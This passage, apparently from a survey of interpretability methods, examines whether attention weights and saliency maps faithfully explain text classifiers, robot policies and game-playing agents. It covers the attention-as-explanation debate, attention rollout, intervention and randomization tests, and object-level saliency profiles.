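In a second experiment, they kept the word vectors the same and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for questions. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most about 0.69. For many texts, they got close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized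 "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the network still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive.

For a classifier with two classes, this result follows largely from arithmetic. The final layer in effect gives each word vector a score $u_i$, and the prediction depends only on the average $\bar u=\sum_i\alpha_i u_i$. Take any word $a$ with a score above this average and any word $b$ with a score below it. Putting all the weight on these two words, with a share of

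$$w=\frac{\bar u-u_b}{u_a-u_b}$$

for $a$ and $1-w$ for $b$, gives exactly the same prediction. For example, an average of −4.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.01. If "movie" has a score of −4 and "was" has a score of −5, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on these two words reproduce it. A word like "was" can have such a low score because the BiLSTM may have added information about "waste" to its vector.

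The exceptions fit this explanation. Changing the weights did change the prediction for records that the network classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that only a few words are strong signs of diabetes. If so, few word vectors have a high score, and moving weight away from them lowers the average.

### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second experiment, in which Jain and Wallace searched for new attention weights separately for each text. The network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace cut this connection, so they didn't show that any trained network would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention is meant to provide one explanation, and that the existence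 of another doesn't make it false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the classification tasks. The first was to train the same network with uniform attention weights. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey or baseball. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news tasks, one of which was hockey or baseball. Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations on that task, so those correlations may reveal little about networks that benefit from attention.

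Next, they trained eight networks from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the weights varied surprisingly little. They varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for the same records.

For a fairer adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. Its loss for each text is

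$$L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $b$ is the original network and $a$ the adversary. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. On all four remaining tasks, they found an adversary that performed as well as the original while its weights differed by an average of 0.40 to 0.52 on the scale that ends at 0.69. So even their stricter test confirmed that very different weights can go with nearly the same predictions, though the weights had less freedom than in Jain and Wallace's search.

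In the remaining test, a simple network that processes each word separately used the weights. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
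| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three tasks and almost tied for best on anemia, while the adversary's weights were usually poor guides. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a more extreme adversary here ($\lambda=0.001$) than the ones that matched the original's performance. On diabetes, that adversary scored only 0.690. The weights from a milder adversary might have been a better guide.

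The test shows that the learned weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM based its prediction on those words. The weights could also reveal the prediction itself, for example by emphasizing praise in positive reviews and complaints in negative ones, much as the shape of a learned mask can reveal an answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They advise caution in treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction, though their results do not rule it out as a plausible one.

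### Measures that add values, gradients and layers

Later work mostly confirmed that the size of an attention weight is an unreliable guide to an input's importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and found that attention only "noisily predicts" the importance of an input. In many cases, a ranking based on gradients predicted the effects of these changes better than the size of the weights did. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), experiments on transformers showed that some heads with high weights could be removed with little effect and that some with low weights were essential.

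One correction multiplies each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. It takes the values into account, because an output $F$ depends on the weights through the sum $z=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$:

$$\alpha_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_i}=\alpha_i\,(g\cdot v_i),\qquad g=\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}.$$

If $F$ is the sum $z$, the formula gives the two elements at the start of this section their actual contributions, 0.09 and 0.5. In a larger network, $g$ also shows which directions of $z$ the later layers respond to. If those layers are nonlinear, the formula is exact only for small changes, and it can't undo mixing that happened before the attention step.

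Attention rollout addresses networks with several layers. As *DEX-AR* (2026) describes it, rollout averages the heads of each layer into a matrix $\bar A^l$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, rescales each row to sum to one, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\hat A^{L}\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^{1},\qquad \hat A^{l}=\mathrm{normalize}(\bar A^{l}+I).$$

Suppose a text token puts all its attention on an image token in the first layer, while the action token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the action token puts all its attention on the text token. The action token never attends directly to the image token, so a map of its weights on the image is black in both layers. Rollout gives the image token a score of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, because the action token can receive image information through the text token. But rollout ignores the value vectors,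 and it always weights the residual connection and the attention equally, regardless of what each carries.

No method wins consistently in tests on image models, so a correction such as rollout has to be tested on the network it is meant to explain. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), removing the patches that rollout marked lowered a vision transformer's confidence to an average of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the last layer's attention (lower is better). On a second dataset, a method that hides random parts of the image beat both. *GLIMPSE* (2025) reports that raw attention did better than rollout on a vision-language model, with deletion scores of 0.904 and 0.975 (lower is better) after disturbing the top 5 percent of patches. On ImageNet, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) gives rollout a faithfulness score of 0.27, compared with 0.34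 for relevance propagation and 0.38 for its own method (higher is better).

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends attention as an explanation, arguing that it must have an explanatory role because a transformer would otherwise perform no better than its ordinary layers alone. This argument shows that the attention steps are useful, but the weights may still be a poor guide to which inputs determined a particular output.

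### Which points apply to agents

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with one attention step. Some agents resemble these classifiers more than others. In the ego-attention driving agent, each value vector describes one vehicle, much as each vector in Jain and Wallace's encoder for separate words describes one word. In Mott's agent, each vector draws on a 36-by-36-pixel window and on memory. In a transformer with many layers, almost any vector may contain information from any part of the input. The text results suggest that weights are most trustworthy in the ego-attention agent, though the correlations measured on film reviews cannot be assumed to hold for traffic.

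How easily other weights can produce the same output also depends on the design. A change $\delta_i$ in the weights leaves the blended vector exactly the same if

$$\sum_i\delta_i=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i\delta_i v_i=0.$$

For $n$ elements whose values each have $d$ numbers, these are $d+1$ conditions, so at least $n-d-1$ independent ways of changing the weights remain. Each head of Mott's agent has 540 cells with values of 184 numbers, so at least 355 ways remain. With 15 vehicles and values of 32 numbers, there would normally be none.

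The ego-attention agent chooses among only three actions, though, so different weights can lead to the same choice. Finding such weights for one state would therefore reveal little about any of these agents. A stricter test, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, would be to train a second agent that takes the same actions in nearly every state but has very different attention maps.

The test with uniform weights needs more care when applied to agents, because an agent can depend on its attention weights even if they don't improve its score. Itaya's Breakout agent scored about the same with and without masks, but inverting the trained policy mask brought it close to random play. Training an agent without attention shows whether the task requires attention. To find out whether a trained agent relies on its attention weights, researchers have to change those weights, as Mott's team did by setting weak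 ones to zero.

Much of the dispute doesn't apply to the patch-selecting agent of Tang and colleagues, because it doesn't blend values. However, a selected position may still have almost no influence on the agent's controller.

### Robot policies built on transformers

A decision transformer treats control as a prediction task, generating the next action from a sequence of earlier states, actions and returns. Studies of decision transformers have mostly displayed the agents' attention without testing whether it is faithful. For example, *A Decision Transformer Approach to Grain Boundary Network Optimization* (2024) uses a heat map to show which crystal grains the network was "looking" at when it rotated one of them. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) uses a relevance method instead of raw attention weights because of Serrano and Smith's findings.

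There is more evidence about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards. Many papers on these models also show attention maps as if their meaning were clear. *WorldGuide* (2026) says that low attention to the background demonstrates "strong immunity to visual distractor noise", but only a test with changed backgrounds could establish that immunity.

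The maps may also differ greatly from the weights. The map in *AimBot* (2025) shows only the eleventh head of the first layer. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages over heads, layers, 16 action queries and ten steps of computation, then subtracts the average map of 100 reference frames and removes negative results. A region that gets the same high attention in every frame therefore disappears from the map. The paper then scales the remaining values and raises them to the power 0.6, so a spot with a tenth of the maximum value appears at a quarter of full brightness.

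Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, compared attention with an intervention method in the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$. Their method blurs random parts of the image, typically with 100 masks, and gives a region a high score if blurring it changes the action a lot. To test the highlights from both methods, they edited irrelevant parts of the image in 1,000 episodes by changing textures, changing geometry and inserting patches. They measured how closely changes in the highlights correlated with changes in the action. Across the three kinds of edit, the correlations were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention and 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their own method.

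Attention followed the changes in action to some extent, but less closely than the intervention method did. The comparison somewhat favours the intervention method, because that method is built from changes in the action. It also tests only whether a highlight changes when it should, so a highlight could pass while marking the wrong objects. Attention is faster to compute, since the weights come from a single run of 0.079 seconds, while 100 masks take 5.18 seconds.

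Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, measured where $\pi_{0.5}$ and another policy, OpenVLA, place their attention. In LIBERO-10, a set of simulated two-part tasks, OpenVLA's strongest attention was on the robot or a relevant object in 96 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for $\pi_{0.5}$. In a separate test, the researchers blocked selected attention connections in all layers. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes for LIBERO-10 and for LIBERO-Spatial, which has simpler tasks.

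| Blocked connections | $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO-10 | $\pi_{0.5}$, Spatial | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 75.5% |
| Action to image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 44.0% |
| Action to text | 39.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between image and text | 0.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between image and text, and action to text | 71.5% | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

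OpenVLA still completed 44 percent of the Spatial tasks when its actions could not attend to the image. The text tokens come after the image in its input and already contained information from it, which the actions could get by attending to the text. The usual map of attention from actions to image does not show this indirect route. $\pi_{0.5}$, by contrast, needed the direct connection to the image in both sets of tasks.

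Neither measurement establishes that the bright patches were the important ones. The 96 percent figure shows that the map is plausible, while the blocking experiment removes attention to bright and dark patches alike. Blocking only the brightest patches, and then an equal number of dark ones, would test whether the bright patches matter more.

One result in the table also shows how an intervention can mislead. Blocking attention between image and text reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on LIBERO-10 from 93.5 percent to zero, but when the actions also couldn't attend to the text, it was 71.5 percent. Missing information can't explain the complete failure, since the actions had even less information in the second case. The isolated text vectors were probably unlike anything in training and disrupted the actions. For such reasons, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls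 an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model's training prepared it for.

Attention can still help diagnose a failure. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked robot policies to pick up a different object from the one usually requested in a scene. The policies mostly went for the usual object. Attention from the word for the new target could also remain on the usual object, which matches what the robots did but doesn't show that the attention caused the mistake.

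Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, tested a corrected attention measure on policies that follow written directions through buildings. They write that attention magnitude alone "does not measure action relevance", so they multiply each weight by its gradient and add steps that favour past images related to the current part of the directions. To score a highlight, they hide the marked regions, measure how far the log-probability of the chosen action falls, and subtract the average fall for random masks. With the policy NaVILA, their method scored 31.98 on one set of routes, compared with 17.66 for the best of three existing methods. On a second set, the scores were closer, at 28.46 and 27.83.

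The comparison doesn't include raw attention, so it can't show how much the gradient adds. The method also sets negative products to zero. If a doorway raises the score for "forward" and an obstacle lowers it, the highlight for "forward" shows the doorway but not the obstacle.

More than one highlight can score well for the same decision. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared three gradient methods on neural policies that plan vehicle routes. The methods were almost equally faithful, but they emphasized different groups of features. The share of decisions that flipped after a change to the top-ranked location differed by at most 0.02 between methods. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a second good explanation doesn't refute the first. It also means that someone who sees only one of these highlights gets an incomplete account.

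### Earlier images and repeated decisions

Unlike a text classifier, which makes one prediction from one text, an agent may also use what it observed earlier. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, blurred a growing share of the past images stored by four navigation policies and measured how much the planned movements changed. In two of the policies, CorrectNav and DualVLN, the effect grew with both the share of blurred images and the distance travelled. A highlight over the current image alone would miss this influence. Because these policies store complete images, a highlight could cover the past ones too, which isn't possible when an LSTM compresses past observations into its memory.

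An agent's actions also change what it observes next. If hiding a lane marking shifts the steering by only half a degree, a test of single decisions would rate the marking as unimportant, but the same small error at every step could take the car off the road. Such a test can also overrate an input if hiding it causes a large error that the agent corrects one step later.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) therefore tests highlights by rerunning the robot's whole task from the same starting state. Its versions of the remove and keep tests, called deletion and insertion, measure how much success the robot loses without the highest-ranked blocks of input and how much it retains with only those blocks. Higher scores are better in both tests. Ranking blocks by their effect on the whole task scored 0.810 for deletion and 0.104 for insertion, compared with 0.780 and 0.017 for leaving out one block at a time and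 ranking by the immediate change in the action. The difference in deletion is within the margin of error, and the low insertion scores mean that the robot rarely succeeded with only the highlighted blocks.

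## Changing the scene to test what a highlight claims

Atrey and colleagues tested explanations drawn from saliency maps by editing the game instead of blurring or hiding parts of the image. Their study and the larger ones that followed tested post-hoc maps of agents without an attention step, but most of the procedures also work on attention maps.

### How rarely researchers tested their explanations

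Atrey and colleagues began with 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of them used such maps to explain what an agent was doing, and they made 46 claims in total, all about Atari games.

| Kind of map | Claims | With an explanation of behaviour | With an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hiding one object at a time | 5 | 4 | 2 |
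| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The 7 percent that later authors cite comes from these three claims out of 46, or 6.5 percent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as "experimentally verified", which is too strong, because the survey counted a claim if its authors offered any further experimental evidence. For one claim, about a Seaquest agent that seemed not to understand its oxygen meter, the researchers only watched more games and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation.

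Annasamy and Sycara ran the other two tests, both of which changed the scene. They suspected that their Ms Pacman agent had memorized positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old actions. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. *Attention Trajectories* lists their agent among those with built-in attention, although the survey classifies both claims under object saliency.

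Eleven papers from before 2020 can't show how often researchers test such claims today. Still, the nine untested attention claims include those by Mott and colleagues about trip wires and forward scanning. The survey doesn't count their test with injected fish, perhaps because it didn't address any of the claims the survey quotes.

### From a bright spot to a testable prediction

In a video game, the game state (the positions of all objects, the score and so on) determines the pixels, and the pixels determine the network's output. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

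- A distortion changes pixels but not the game state. Blurring the ball is an example.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept in question, such as when an experimenter mirrors the bricks in Breakout but leaves a gap in the wall.
- A "fat-hand" intervention changes more than intended. Moving the player away from one enemy, for example, also changes its distance to all the others.

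"The agent watches the score" is hard to refute, because watching doesn't imply any particular behaviour. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern for such claims:

$$\{X\}\ \text{is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned}\ \{R\}\ \text{resulting in}\ \{B\}.$$

Here $X$ is a set of objects or concepts, $R$ is what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and $B$ is a behaviour. For the score, the claim is that the agent has learned to use the score as a guide to the board and therefore follows similar paths in every game. If so, showing the agent a false score should make it leave its usual path.

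They made these changes in ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar with A2C, an actor-critic method, and made gradient, blurring and object saliency maps of the same altered states.

Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that agents playing Breakout aim the ball at tunnels in the wall of bricks. A gap in the wall was highly salient, which fits that explanation. If the explanation were right, the saliency should also move with the gap. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the gap weakened as the gap moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. They concluded that the saliency depended on location, not on the tunnel itself.

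In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps differed from normal play in all four conditions, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the display hardly changed.

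They take this as evidence that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. But a faithful map should keep marking the score if the agent keeps using it, and the changes in reward suggest that it did. So the experiment supports the simple claim that the score matters to this agent. The map can't show which numbers on the display will harm the agent's play.

The statistics also need correcting. For object saliency, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. According to the paper's text, all but one are insignificant, but its table shows that all but one are significant. The $p$-values are consistent with a sample of 1,000 data points, presumably successive time steps. These steps aren't independent, so the significance means little, and the correlations are weak in any case.

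In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognize nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of normal play, object saliency showed no consistent relation to distance. Blurring maps did show one, although the paper reports no such relation. For all five enemies, saliency rose as distance fell, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the relation largely disappeared, though these samples were smaller. The original correlation may therefore have come from something else that varies with distance. They fitted only straight lines, which could miss an agent that reacts only to enemies within a few steps.

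The tunnel and enemy studies recorded how the saliency changed but not whether the agent aimed the ball or avoided the enemy, so they test only part of each claim. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) raises the related objection that when such a hypothesis fails, the experiment can't show whether the map was unfaithful or the person misread a faithful one.

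A fuller version of the procedure would record the action as well:

1. Name the highlighted object, what the agent supposedly uses it for, and the action that should follow.
2. Save a state of the game together with the agent's memory, if it has one.
3. Change only that object in the game, and record the new highlight and the new action probabilities.
4. Restore the saved state and make a change of similar size to something the highlight leaves dark. The action should stay the same.
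5. Repeat this in many states, chosen before anyone looks at the results.

To test the claim about trip wires in Space Invaders, the experimenter would place a bullet inside the bright spot beside the ship in one run, and outside the spot but equally close to the ship in another. If the agent dodges only the bullet inside the spot, the result supports the claim. If it dodges both, the bullet's distance from the ship is a simpler explanation for the dodging.

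### Randomizing what the agent has learned

Scene changes test one claim at a time. Huber and colleagues wanted a test that could compare whole methods without anyone having to interpret the maps. They trained Deep Q-Networks on Ms Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods in 1,000 states of each game:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small square at a time with a single colour.
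- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA measures the effect on the chosen action relative to the others.
- RISE covers many random parts of the image at once and averages the results.
- LIME divides the image into regions of similar colour, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the outputs.

Huber and colleagues took their first test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's parameters contain what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace those parameters. For example, the gradient map of $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. They randomized the output layer, then the layer before it, and so on back to the input. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original.

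Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE and SARFA passed. LIME passed on two of the three measures of similarity, but not on the third, which responds to edges. LIME's maps have the same edges whatever the network has learned, because its regions depend only on the image.

The blurring method did poorly at the output layer, the layer that turns the network's final features into scores for the actions. In the preprint of the study, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) attribute this to the way it adds up changes in the scores of all actions. A short calculation supports them. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, it changes the scores by $W\Delta h$, where $W$ is the output layer's matrix. For a random $W$ with $n$ actions and independent entries of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected saliency is

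$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right]=\tfrac12\,n\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2.$$

The map therefore mostly shows how much each blur disturbs the hidden layer, whatever the output layer has learned. By contrast, the score of one chosen action changes by $w_a\cdot\Delta h$, which depends strongly on that action's weights $w_a$. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action, the map depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

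This makes the blurring method a weaker test of attention. Mott's comparison with blurring maps can show that the attended regions affect the network, but it is less informative about why the agent chose one action over another.

A map can pass this test without being faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. For example, a map that changes at random with the parameters would pass.

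### Revealing the brightest pixels first

Huber and colleagues also measured faithfulness with an insertion test. They replaced every pixel in a frame, then restored the original pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2 percent of the frame, beginning with the most salient. If the map is faithful, the network's output for the original action should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They left out the reverse test, deletion, because it resembles how these methods make their maps.

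The test has four versions. The replacement pixels are either black or random noise. The output is either the action value $q(I,a)$, which largely reflects how good the state is, or the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the average of the available actions $\mathcal A$:

$$A(I,a)=q(I,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A}q(I,a').$$

The table shows the average areas for Ms Pacman. In the last row, the map itself is random.

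| Method | Value, black | Advantage, black | Value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blurring method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
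| LIME (SLIC regions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method did well in every version of the test. Occlusion with black squares scored almost six times as high as a random map when the test also used black, but fell below the random map when the test used noise. With grey squares, the result reversed. A saliency map of this kind therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular replacement, and the ranking of methods depends on which replacement the experimenter chooses.

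Across all four games, the blurring method beat the random map in all eight tests with black pixels, often narrowly, but in only three of the eight tests with noise. SARFA was usually best for the advantage, and occlusion was usually best for the value. This matches the maps themselves. The SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined never marked the game score, which indicates how well the game is going, while the other methods regularly marked it.

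These results are probably close to the best the methods can do within three seconds per map. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states, using the same insertion test, and kept the best that met that time limit.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) chooses a separate replacement for each game. It runs insertion and deletion on a trained policy with frames of the form

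$$s\odot m+r\odot(1-m),$$

where $s$ is the state, $m$ marks the visible pixels and $r$ is the game's reference value. A replacement that resembles the game's background should disturb the agent less than noise. It can also make a hidden object vanish instead of turning it into a black patch, though it may still remove an object that the game always shows.

### Adding up saliency by object

Insertion tests examine trained agents one frame at a time. *Attention Trajectories*, by Beylier and colleagues, tracks what agents use throughout training and across groups of agents. The paper uses "attention" to mean post-hoc saliency. Its main experiments use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back layer by layer. The method divides each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

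They reduce the resulting maps to one number per object. The first pass finds the neurons in the last hidden layer that together carry at least 90 percent of the output's relevance, a set $S$. The second pass traces each of these neurons back to the pixels. The share of object $o_j$, averaged over a set $\mathbf X$ of 50 inputs, is

$$h(o_j)=\frac{1}{|\mathbf X|}\sum_{x\in \mathbf X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_j}R_p^{(k)}(x).$$

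$R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $P_j$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to neuron $k$. Suppose two neurons have relevance 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball accounts for 0.5 of the first and 0.2 of the second. The ball then gets $0.6\times0.5+0.3\times0.2=0.36$.

Beylier and colleagues call the list of these numbers a hierarchical attention profile. They used the same 50 inputs throughout training, so any change in the profile comes from the network, not the images. They then compared profiles between conditions and repeated the analysis with gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) and blurring. They also tested the agents' behaviour.

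A profile can show only the objects chosen for labelling. Everything else counts as background and is left out, so the profile would not show a trip wire in empty space. The 50 inputs also exclude frames in which objects overlap.

Larger objects also get more saliency. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share of the saliency rose even in untrained networks. Comparing the ball with the bricks in one agent is therefore less reliable than comparing the bricks' share between two agents that see the same images.

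### Bricks, a second ball and a simulated arm

For the first study, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. All four algorithms used the same architecture, but A2C and PPO learn a policy, while DQN and QR-DQN learn action values. In Breakout, saliency moved early in training from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60 percent in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20 percent in A2C and PPO.

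This difference led to a prediction that the experimenters could test. They changed the colour of the bricks and measured

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}},$$

where $r$ is the average reward over ten episodes. For DQN and QR-DQN, $\Delta r$ approached −1 during training, which means almost complete failure. For A2C and PPO it was about zero. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of them.

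This is some of the best evidence that a saliency measure can predict behaviour, because it includes both a change to a salient object and a control. But the relation isn't proportional, since recolouring the bricks didn't harm A2C or PPO, even though both still gave the bricks a fifth of the saliency. The test also changed only the bricks' colour, and an agent may use their positions without depending on their colour.

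Beylier and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the replay buffer, in which DQN and QR-DQN store past experience for repeated training. They varied its size from 100 to 1,000,000 steps. With the two larger buffers, the bricks' share was substantially higher, rising in one case from about 25 to 60 percent. DQN agents with smaller buffers were also more robust to the new colours. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN. Each setting had only three agents.

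In all four games, profiles differed more between algorithms than within them. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the algorithms scored 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms Pacman. Each result has $p=0.01$, the smallest value possible with the test's 99 random reorderings.

The second study varied the reward in a custom version of Pong. One group of A2C agents played with a normal ball and a second ball that earned nothing. The other group also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. Across 50 agents per group, saliency was highest on the normal ball in the first group and on the second ball in the other, with a separation of 0.97.

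To relate saliency to behaviour, the experimenters gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. The first group still gave the worthless ball some saliency and sometimes played it, which the experimenters couldn't have learned from the score alone.

The match between saliency and preference is weaker evidence than the recoloured bricks, because the reward could have caused both. The opponent's paddle also makes the profiles harder to interpret, because the game moves it to the same height as the normal ball. An agent could track that ball by reading its height from the paddle, and the saliency would then fall on the paddle.

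In the third study, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. They received camera images and proprioception, the body's own signals about joint angles and forces. In one task, they used a joystick to park a toy car. Saliency on proprioception rose while they learned to reach the joystick, and saliency on vision rose once the reward depended on parking.

In the other task, a screen showed a colour and the agent had to press the matching button. Because the buttons never moved, an agent could find them using only its sense of its arm's position (proprioception), which did get more saliency than vision. When Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, saliency on the buttons was higher than in agents trained with fixed buttons ($p=0.009$, ten agents per group). With gradients, the difference was in the same direction, but the test was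 inconclusive.

They suggest that the original agents had overfitted to proprioception. This is plausible, but the agents trained with moving buttons scored only −4.5 ± 12.0 on average, compared with 76.4 ± 0.25 for the original agents, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they needed to see. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones. If those agents still reach for the old positions, they aren't using the image of the buttons.

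The main patterns in the two game studies appeared with all four saliency methods, although the exact shares differed. For example, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the other methods did. The agreement across methods rules out some errors specific to one method, but all four may favour large objects. The test with recoloured bricks is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any saliency method.

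### Which of these tests work on attention maps

Scene changes work on any agent, whatever produced the highlight, but agents with memory require some care. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier interventions. An experimenter testing Mott's agent would therefore restore the states of both LSTMs before each change. The experimenter would also have to use a fixed set of sequences instead of a fixed set of single images like the one Beylier and colleagues used, because the agent's attention map also depends on the preceding frames.

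Deletion is a fairer test of attention than of the maps Huber and colleagues compared, because attention weights aren't computed by deleting parts of the input. But deletion and insertion both change the input, so the agent computes new weights at every step, and the experimenter has to rank the regions by the original map and keep that order. In Mott's agent, each cell draws on a wider area than the pixels directly under it, so revealing only those pixels for a bright cell would restore just part of what the cell contained.

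The randomization check needs the most adaptation. Replacing the decoder in the ego-attention driving agent with random numbers would make the car drive at random but leave the attention weights on the vehicles in a given scene unchanged. The ten patches that Tang and colleagues' agent selects for a given frame would also stay the same if its controller were random. Such highlights fail the check at the output layer by construction, because the network computes them before it runs the later layers.

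Randomizing the layers before the attention step is more useful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran such a check on an image classifier with a built-in saliency map, and the maps changed considerably when all the classifier's blocks were random. The same check could help settle whether the Interpretable Feature Extractor's masks highlight objects only because they contrast with the background. If so, masks from random layers should highlight them too.

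Object profiles are the easiest to adapt, since an experimenter can add up attention weights instead of relevance. The comparison of three driving agents with different rewards, described earlier, did something similar for types of road user and route. Agents that attend to a list of vehicles don't need the sum. For an image, the profile should include the background, so that it doesn't miss trip wires, and should keep the attention heads separate. Where windows overlap, the profile can't reliably separate two objects that are close together.

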